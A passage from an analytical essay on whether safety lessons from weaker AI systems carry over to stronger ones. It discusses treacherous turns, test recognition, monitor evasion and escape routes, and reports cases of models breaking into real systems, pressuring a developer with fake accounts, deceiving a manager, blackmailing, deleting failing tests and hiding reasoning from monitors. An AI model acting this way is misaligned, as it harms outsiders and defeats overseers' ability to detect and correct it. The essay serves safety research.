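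Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before their computing power has grown much. Whether a small correction matters depends on the starting value of *r*. In another of his invented examples, efficiency appears to grow 3.3 times a year but grows only 2.5 times when measured at constant computing power. That would lower an *r* of 1.5 to about 1.1, which is still enough for an explosion, but it would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is not.

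### How much AI sped up research in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Writing code is only part of research, so putting 80% into the formula, which gives a fivefold speed-up, would overstate the gain. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI does 80% of it, then *f* is 0.4 and the speed-up is about 1.7. People also have to read what the AI writes, and Anthropic found that code review had become a new bottleneck.

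Claude is better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one test, it has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method on a scale from 0%, where the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

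Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor decision, and asked Claude models what to do next without showing them what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

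The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, 2026).

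Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress would imply a much larger speed-up for researchers. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If better methods used to supply 60% of the growth and larger runs the other 40%, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the figure at 2 to 3 times. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Since the easy ideas are also running out faster, she guesses that the speed-up is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12 times, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them. By the bottleneck formula, a company would get a tenfold speed-up if AI did 90% of the tasks instantly.

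In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that when researchers get faster, their company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and some of the extra progress then comes from the chips. The company might not have wanted those chips without AI, but a takeoff on fixed hardware could not get the progress they add.

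In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's rate of progress may instead have roughly doubled in late 2025 because of large-scale reasoning training, which had helped OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's rate also roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024, and AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, as it found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of AI capability. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, and the dispute is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, steady rate if the cause was a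 single change in training, but should keep getting faster if the cause is AI doing research.

At the low end of the estimates, Anthropic's progress is 1.4 times as fast as before and AI accounts for less than half of the increase, so AI has raised the pace by less than 20%. At the high end, researchers are already working about ten times as fast with the help of systems that cannot replace them. The evidence leans towards a large effect, but it does not show that *k* has passed 1.

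The third premise depends on what "start a takeoff" means. AI below human level at research probably can't carry out a takeoff by itself, because it still needs people to choose problems and notice mistakes. But it can help a company build a successor that doesn't need people. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

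The premise is therefore fairly convincing if it means only that weak AI cannot escape people who are trying to stop it, but weak AI can probably help people start something they will later be unable to stop.

### Takeoff and other catastrophes

Weak AI could still be dangerous even if takeoff risk were low, because people can do harm with existing systems, without a loop that produces much more capable ones. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers needs it to be good at hacking, not at AI research. GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox even though similar open-weight models struggled with office work.

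Some catastrophes require neither a takeoff nor a malicious person. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general ability. They call AI "prepotent" if its use would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. They think any of several abilities might be enough to make AI prepotent, such as doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than people can respond, or persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

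A virus is the clearest case of danger without high intelligence. It isn't cleverer than its victim in any sense, but it can kill a person as a side effect of copying itself, and to do so it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. Critch and Krueger add that no single AI system need be at fault, because many systems could together cause a disaster through their effects on one another and on people.

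Yudkowsky noted that a hard takeoff could be good or bad depending on the AI's goals. It would mainly make any fault in those goals much harder to correct. So a laboratory that wants to know whether a weak system is safe needs a separate test for each danger. If a model fails at inventing training methods, that is some evidence that it won't start a takeoff, but almost no evidence about whether it can break into a bank.

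## Whether weaker systems can be studied safely and show their faults

Goertzel's 2010 programme of building early systems and studying them requires that the experiments cause no serious harm and that the systems' behaviour reveal their aims. Either condition can hold without the other. A system on an isolated computer may be unable to hurt anybody and still mislead researchers about what it would do elsewhere, while one with an internet connection may reveal its faults clearly by doing harm, such as breaking into someone else's server.

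### Passive safety

A system is passively safe if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Researchers do not have to trust or understand such a system to study it safely. They can be completely wrong about its aims, discover the mistake and try again, which is how engineers learn about most machines.

Passive safety depends on a system's access and setting as well as its ability. Suppose a model can write working attacks on common software. On a computer with no network connection, it can do little damage beyond that computer. Online, the same model can reach banks and hospitals, and a thousand copies can reach many of them at once. The model's ability is the same in each case, so testing ability alone can't establish passive safety. The model may also suddenly stop being passively safe if somebody connects it to a network or steals a copy.

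Several incidents in 2026 showed how easily researchers can be wrong about whether a test is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems without permission. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and in August the company found the fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incident as serious.

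The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

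None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the models may still have been passively safe in the strict sense. But some of the incidents harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They also show that a model can be online even when the laboratory planned to test it offline.

Stricter isolation lowers the chance that people fail to contain an AI, but it may raise the chance that they fail to give it safe goals, because an AI with little human contact has less opportunity to learn what people value. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a model in which the risk of catastrophe is a product of several probabilities, including these two.

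Suppose that without isolation the chance of failed containment is 0.5 and the chance of unsafe goals is 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. If isolation halves the chance of failed containment to 0.25 but raises the chance of unsafe goals to 0.9, the product is 0.225, so isolation slightly increases the overall risk. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation, while Goertzel has argued that an AI in close contact with people is less likely to go wrong. Baum and colleagues suggest that developers could limit the increase in the chance of unsafe goals by including a large record of human decisions and ethical thinking inside the closed environment. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone isolates them, so isolation probably raises the chance of unsafe goals less than it seemed it would in 2017.

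### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Even perfectly safe experiments would be of limited use if a system with bad aims behaved well in all of them. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how years of apparently good evidence could be misleading in this way.

In his story, AI gradually takes over the operation of trains, cars and military robots. There are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck that hits oncoming traffic or a drone that fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People reasonably conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer.

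A group of researchers then develops an early general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage. Its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. By this time the people who predicted disaster have been wrong for years, and large industries depend on AI. The researchers let the system out. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to pursue its real aims. Bostrom sums up the reversal as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

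The accidents in the story happen because the AI lacks ability, while the final disaster happens because a capable AI has the wrong aims. A falling accident rate is therefore good evidence that the AI is becoming more capable, but almost no evidence about its aims.

A weak system with bad aims has a reason to cooperate, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if they discovered those aims. LessWrong's reference entry *Treacherous Turn* adds that cooperation may also be the best way for a weak system to get what it wants. It might trade with people only because it can't yet take things by force.

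Bostrom also describes a turn that begins without any deceit. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it gets better at both as it becomes more able. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Researchers looking for lies before then would find none, because the fault is in what the AI would do with an option it has not thought of yet.

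If treacherous turns are possible, good behaviour under test is limited evidence of good aims. Suppose that of 1,000 AI systems, 900 have good aims, 50 have bad aims and hide them perfectly, and 50 have bad aims and hide them poorly. Researchers give each system ten tests. The first two groups always pass, but systems in the third have a 50% chance of passing each test, so fewer than one in a thousand of them will pass all ten. The share of systems with bad aims falls from 10% before testing to about 5.3% among those that pass, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would leave it at 5.3%. To reduce it further, researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as an understanding of what happens inside the systems.

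Good behaviour can still be some evidence that a system's aims are good. In the example, the tests removed nearly all the clumsy deceivers. How much a passed test should reassure us depends on how many systems with bad aims can hide them, and Goertzel expects that very few weak systems can.

### The sordid stumble

The "sordid stumble" is Baum and colleagues' name for the claim that an AI without the values people want will reveal this by its behaviour before it becomes able to deceive them about it. Forum discussions often attribute the scenario to Goertzel. He holds roughly this view, and Baum and colleagues introduced the name in 2017 because he had not given it one.

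Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He proposed studying AI below human level to learn under what conditions systems turn on their makers, and whether a closer relationship between systems and makers makes this less likely.

He gave his main reason the following year in the paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". The paper's Value Learning Thesis is that an AGI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it interactively while its intelligence rises toward theirs.

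This argument is mostly about which values an AI will acquire, while the sordid stumble is about what happens once an AI has the wrong ones. Baum and colleagues connect the two by reading Goertzel as saying that an AI is likely to do things people dislike before it learns that people dislike them, and before it learns to fake better behavior. People would still be smarter than the AI and in control of it, so they could see through its lies and reprogram it.

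They gave the stumble a weight of 0.9 and the turn a weight of 0.1. They noted that AI could already learn complex tasks such as recognising faces but was nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They also expected bad behaviour to appear early enough to leave people plenty of time to respond. Using these weights, and others for separate disagreements about values, they put the risk of catastrophe at about 25%. If we swap the two weights, the risk rises only to about 29%, because they assumed that judging an AI's values is a fairly minor part of containing it. They had little confidence in any of the numbers.

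Goertzel's point about lies has some force, because a liar has to remember the false story and keep it consistent with everything else people might discover. But an AI waiting for a better opportunity may not need a story. It can do its assigned work properly and leave no inconsistencies for anyone to notice. The difficulty of lying mainly affects an AI that keeps misbehaving and has to cover it up.

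A system may not need to be clever to behave differently under test. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, reports that simple digital organisms in an evolution experiment came to behave differently inside the test environment than outside it. The experimenter had removed organisms based on their test results, so those that did well on the test survived, even though they had no plans or beliefs about the experimenter.

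Modern AI also learns some of the necessary skills in ordinary training. A language model learns from text in which people lie, detect lies and discuss whether AI might deceive them, so it does not have to invent deception. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that problem-solving skill carries over similarly. An AI that can save merchants money by bypassing an unnecessary middleman can also notice when its human overseers are slowing a task down.

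According to LessWrong, many training tasks reward an AI for being more capable, while relatively few reward it for having exactly the goals people have. If so, an AI's ability to understand its overseers may improve much faster than its values do.

### The intervals each view assumes

The disagreement is largely about timing. Suppose a system's ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and its bad aims begin to affect its behaviour at 20 points. Suppose also that it can conceal those aims at 50 points, and that no one can stop it from acting on them at 80. People then have three years in which the faults are visible, followed by three in which the system looks better than it is. If ability rises by 30 points a year, each period lasts only one year. The fast progress many forecasters now expect would therefore shorten the period of visible faults, even if Goertzel is right about the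 order of events.

| Interval | Sordid stumble | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| From having bad aims to being able to conceal them | Long, with obvious misbehaviour | Short, or uneventful because good behaviour still serves the aims |
| From being able to conceal them to being able to act on them | Hardly matters, because people have already fixed or scrapped the system | Long enough for people to come to trust the system |

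The two can also happen in sequence. An early model misbehaves clumsily, its developers train away the misbehaviour they noticed, and a more able successor keeps the same aims without the clumsiness. The early failure protects people only if the developers correct the aims that caused it. This is harder than correcting the behaviour, and the results may look the same at first.

A system might also become able to do great harm before it can conceal anything. In the example, that would happen if it could do such harm at 40 points but could not hide its aims until 50. There would be no treacherous turn, since the system could not hide its fault, but the first clear sign of the fault might be the disaster. So the stumble is reassuring only while systems remain passively safe.

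If Bostrom is right that an AI could behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong enough, the turn would come at the first critical try, the first time a safety method must work on a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Researchers would have had no warning, because their results from earlier systems would have been good.

### Visible faults

When Karnofsky published *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* in 2022, researchers had hardly any deceptive AI to study. He was unsure whether the systems of the time could learn to deceive their supervisors even if people deliberately trained them to. He hoped researchers would create early examples while there was little risk that an AI could defeat humanity.

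Researchers no longer have to wait for deception to appear. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites Hagendorff's finding that advanced language models can understand and use deception, an ability that earlier, weaker models lacked. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, calls deception an empirically demonstrated risk and argues that sufficiently capable systems inevitably deceive when they have an incentive and the circumstances trigger it. "Inevitably" is too strong, since experiments show only that some systems deceive in some conditions.

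*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one such experiment. Researchers told a model to manage a portfolio of shares, put it under pressure with a message about the company's poor results, and gave it an insider tip about a profitable trade. When the model later reported to its manager, it sometimes gave a deceptive account. The researchers could read its written reasoning, which included a plan to avoid admitting that it had used the tip. In another fictional scenario, a model discovered an employee's affair and blackmailed him.

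These are fairly good examples of a stumble, because researchers could see the models misbehave. The scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to dismiss, because it affected real people and the institute had not tried to provoke it.

The incidents of 2026 are also some evidence that today's models are not patiently hiding their aims. A system that wanted to win people's trust before taking over would have little to gain from attacking a stranger's computer during a safety test. The behaviour is a serious fault, but it looks more like excessive pursuit of an assigned task, or a mistaken belief about which targets were real.

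The evidence also counts against one part of Goertzel's view, that deception would be too difficult for a system below human level. Models that can't meet the standards of an ordinary research office can already deceive people in simple ways. Current evidence supports the claim that some bad behaviour appears early, but not that all of it does, because researchers can count only the faults they have found.

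A visible fault also helps only if somebody looks for it. Nobody discovered the January incident with Claude for about seven months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts. Baum and colleagues had allowed for the possibility that an AI that is bad at deception could still succeed if people made little effort to catch it. As companies run more copies of their models, people can read a smaller share of what the models do, and other AI does more of the checking. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts.

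### Test recognition

If an AI can tell that people are testing it and then behaves differently, the test results may be a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use.

The effect could be large. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the situations they classify as real and never in those they classify as tests. The older model correctly classifies 20% of tests, so it misbehaves in 8% of all tests. The newer one correctly classifies 80%, so it misbehaves in 2%. The newer model looks four times as safe in testing, but both misbehave equally often in real use.

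Karnofsky compared this problem to the case of Lance Armstrong, a cyclist who seemed unusually clean while other riders failed drug tests but turned out to have run a sophisticated doping operation. A model whose record improves after training may have become less deceptive, better at deception, or better at judging when people would catch it.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If it came from training, researchers saw a fault in a weaker system and reduced it, as Goertzel hoped, but if it came from awareness of the evaluation, the same results should make people more worried.

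A well-meaning model might recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else, so recognising a test is not in itself a sign of bad aims. A model may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been given reason to believe that their targets were simulated, so they may have attacked real systems that they would otherwise have left alone. Mistaking a test for the real world, or the real world for a test, can make a model's behaviour under test differ from its behaviour in the world.

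*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current systems can already deceive, understand their own circumstances and plan strategically, which are the building blocks of a treacherous turn. This seems right, but a system can have these abilities without having a hidden aim and the patience to pursue it for months. The evidence for a treacherous turn therefore mostly shows that systems are becoming able to carry one out. The institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models are harder to oversee.

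### METR's review

By late 2026, the case that leading models were safe enough to study still depended mainly on their limited abilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It argued in part that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If a model did have such misalignment, the company thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

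METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

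The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers, who were outsiders with more incentive than Anthropic to look for problems, reached the same rating on less reassuring grounds.

METR's reason is close to a claim of passive safety, and it gets weaker as models become more able. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the comparable risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, the company rated the risk "low". The two reports differ in scope, so the change in wording doesn't measure a change in risk, but it is what one would expect if more able models had reduced the margin of safety. To give a later, stronger model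 the same rating, Anthropic would need better evidence about the model's aims or better safeguards, because it could rely less on the model's weakness.

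## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Even if researchers can safely study weak systems and correct their faults, the corrections still have to work on later systems, which will be more capable and have opportunities that the earlier ones never had. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that experience with weak systems will leave developers badly prepared for this, because many of the problems in giving a superintelligence the right aims "don't naturally appear at lower, passively safe levels of capability". Developers would then have to solve those problems on the first critical try, without having practised on weaker systems.

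### The first critical try

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons to expect disaster, says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". This is a problem for AI developers because they depend on second tries more than most engineers do. They train a model, see what it does wrong, and change the training until it stops, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

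Later tries are critical too, because even if the first system able to take over has good aims, the next one still needs them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses a more general term, "dangerous input", for any situation in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. His plan starts with AI that follows instructions on safe inputs, where a mistake does little harm. The good behaviour then has to extend to dangerous inputs, where a single mistake may be disastrous.

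MIRI compares testing an AI with choosing someone for a powerful job. Giving candidates power in a board game while they know you are watching won't show whether they would abuse real power, because even people who aren't very intelligent can behave well until a real opportunity comes along. MIRI accepts that a good enough theory of intelligence might one day predict an AI's later behaviour from its behaviour in training. But the final test of the theory would be to give a superintelligence a real chance to take over.

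The comparison works well for a candidate who already plans to abuse the job. It leaves out that people usually choose candidates by what they did with smaller amounts of real power. A club treasurer who never stole from the club might still steal from a bank, but the clean record is some evidence of honesty.

Christiano made a similar point in an earlier reply to Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky often switched between claiming that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second. Satellite engineers are in roughly this position. They can test every component in a vacuum chamber, but they can't switch off gravity or find out in a month what will break after four years in orbit. Many satellites work the first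 time, though many fail.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* used the same example to explain why AI might be harder. Unlike a satellite, which can't detect whether it is in a test chamber or in space, a superintelligence would know whether it had a genuine opportunity to take over. The participant imagined a satellite with an external switch that selects between two programs, one for test mode and one for launch mode. The engineers must test it in test mode and launch it in launch mode, so they could remove every bug they found and still have little idea what would happen after launch.

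### Yudkowsky's dragon

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought MIRI's claim about passively safe levels was true only if AI became superhuman quickly. If progress were gradual over several years, he expected developers to have time to experiment and to meet many of the problems early.

Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress removes the difficulty. He asked readers to imagine raising a dragon in a city. The young dragon is harmless, and its keepers learn a great deal about it. The adult could burn the city down, so whatever they learned has to work on the adult the first time. This holds whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. Having a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at different rates, doesn't help either, because at some point the dragons together become able to destroy the city.

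Shlegeris granted that there is a leap and that nobody can remove all the risk from it, but he objected to Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that the leap will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody has tested it there. Researchers can test a safety method only in a different kind of situation from the one where it has to work. Anyone who expects the method to fail for this reason has to say which difference between the situations would break it.

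This seems right as a criticism of the dragon argument, which shows that there is a leap however fast the dragon grows but doesn't establish how large the leap is. If growth is slow, the last harmless dragon is almost as large as the first deadly one.

Small steps, however, help a great deal against faults that show up at once but hardly at all against faults that stay hidden until the AI can act on them. Suppose an AI becomes able to take over only at its tenth upgrade, and each upgrade has an independent 5% chance of introducing a dangerous fault. If faults show up at once, researchers can correct any from the first nine upgrades, so only a fault from the tenth is fatal, and the risk is 5%. If faults stay hidden, as in a treacherous turn, a fault from any of the ten upgrades is fatal, and the risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

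Shlegeris accepted this about AI that is working against its developers. He thought it would be foolish to keep giving such systems more power just because they had not yet misused it, since the developers would fail to see a problem for the same reason that the takeover would succeed. If the systems are not working against anyone, he saw much less reason for things to go wrong at the moment they become strong enough to take over. He proposed making sure of their motives beforehand, so that the leap to that level of strength would be an ordinary one.

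### Two thresholds

Shlegeris also distinguished the capability level at which AI may start wanting to take over from the level at which it will be able to. Yudkowsky's argument conflates the two, but Shlegeris saw no strong reason for them to be close. Individual people are clever enough to plot against others, but almost never to overpower humanity.

If AI wants to take over long before it can, researchers will have weak systems with dangerous motives to study. They can test ways to remove those motives, and they have a good chance of catching any plotting because the systems are much less capable than they are. If AI can take over long before it wants to, people will have systems that are better than they are at nearly everything and are not trying to harm them, and they can use those systems to work on alignment.

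The bad case is that AI reaches both levels at the same time. As Shlegeris himself said, this depends partly on how fast AI progresses, because faster progress leaves less time between the two levels.

One participant raised a difficulty with the hopeful version, in which AI systems want to take over before they are able to. If the wish appears in very weak systems, researchers have plenty of time to work on it, but the systems they cure of it are very unlike the ones that could succeed. Shlegeris replied that it matters which capability one means. This is a fair answer, because AI's abilities are so uneven. A system could be about as good as its strongest successors at thinking about its own situation and still be hopeless at running factories or defeating an army. Curing that system would teach researchers more than curing one that was weak at everything.

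The other hopeful version has a weakness too, because an AI can turn against people without any earlier deceit, as in Bostrom's story of the sponsor. Another commenter imagined an AI that thinks over its values and sincerely concludes that it prefers a future without humans. If this happens after the AI becomes able to take over, the years when it was able but unwilling help only if people used them to prepare.

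### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky then gave a numerical illustration, assuming for the sake of argument that progress is gradual and developers are careful. In it, 24 things change between systems whose failures people can survive and systems whose failures kill them. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of these changes. They anticipate six more and recreate them in the laboratory. The remaining six take them by surprise. Two thirds of the solutions they invented and tested still work despite the surprises, but one third fail, which he concluded would be fatal.

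When a questioner asked what changes he meant, his examples included AI becoming smarter than any individual, AIs together becoming smarter than humanity, each generation of AI writing the next, and AI getting access to options it never had in training. The questioner expected these changes to come one at a time if progress was gradual. Cooperation between AIs was a possible exception. If each system joins a revolt only when it expects enough others to join, they might all join at once.

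Another commenter asked why two thirds of the solutions were not enough. Suppose the solutions are monitors for dangerous thoughts. If even one raises the alarm, people can switch the system off, so a malicious AI has to get past all of them.

The disagreement is about how many of the solutions must work for the system to be safe, which Yudkowsky did not specify. Suppose there are six solutions, and each independently has a 2/3 chance of still working in a stronger system. The chance of safety is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, if all six must work, and 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9%, if any one is enough.

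These figures are extreme because they assume that the solutions fail independently. The chance is 67% in both cases if the six solutions survive or fail together, as they would if a single flaw defeated them all. The middle row below assumes a 50% chance that they are linked in this way.

| How failures are related | All six must hold | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 99.9% |
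| Even chance of a shared fate | 38% | 83% |
| Entirely shared | 67% | 67% |

Some real safety measures back each other up, such as several monitors on the same computer. Others guard different escape routes, and these must all hold, because an AI that wants to get out needs only one route that nobody has guarded well enough. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many ways of taking over at once, only one of which has to work. If there are six routes with one measure on each, the chance that every route stays blocked is the 9% above. With two independent measures on each route, it rises to 49%, and with three, to 80%.

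Extra layers of protection are worth having, but they are unlikely to be independent. Many of today's monitors read what a model writes while it reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. A model that can do its dangerous thinking without writing it down gets past every monitor of this kind. This is also an example of a safety method becoming less useful as models improve.

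If an AI is looking for a way to escape, probably almost every safety measure has to work, and many of them are likely to fail together. The exception is a measure that gives the AI good aims. An AI that doesn't want to escape won't search for an unguarded route, so success with this measure would make up for failures in nearly all the others. Safety therefore depends mostly on whether alignment training that works on weaker systems also works on stronger ones.

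Yudkowsky's illustration assumes that researchers deal with every change they notice, but he doubted that real developers would. He pointed out that a Claude model was deleting tests that its code failed, and that nobody had put off building stronger models until this was fixed. Shlegeris answered that this was a poor example of a surprise, because people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this kind of cheating for years. He also thought it had become rarer as developers improved their methods, even though the models had become more capable.

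Researchers have found a few odd effects, such as models that misbehave in many ways after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Shlegeris said he would change his mind and expect more surprises if effects like that turned up with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and weaker models did not show them even when researchers went back and looked. He did not think many of the known effects were of this kind. Yudkowsky considered it irrelevant what researchers could have discovered on weaker models if they did not discover it: "Death requires only that we do not infer one key truth".

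Shlegeris asked whether careful people could learn enough from weak systems, whereas Yudkowsky asked whether the people actually building AI will learn enough from them. Recent events favour Yudkowsky on the second question. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to two faults in its models' alignment that the company had already described when it released earlier models.

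### How alignment training carries over

Experiments can show whether training in one kind of situation improves a model's behaviour in another. The most detailed experiments come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, and which kinds of training would stop it.

Their explanation is itself an example of a lesson that failed to carry over. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training in harmless behaviour used conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for one that could read a company's e-mail and act by itself. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI that behaves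 badly. In one of the scenarios, it misbehaved more often when it had a name other than Claude.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios meant to prompt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour afterwards |
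|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The last result is surprising because the AI in those examples only talks to somebody who could get what they want by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The AI itself faces no temptation and takes no action. Yet these examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

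The two kinds of training differed mainly in their effects on tests that resembled neither. Examples close to the blackmail test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. The advice examples did improve the audit results. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios like the test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on examples close to a test risky because it makes a fault harder to detect but removes little of it.

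Other indirect methods helped. The researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

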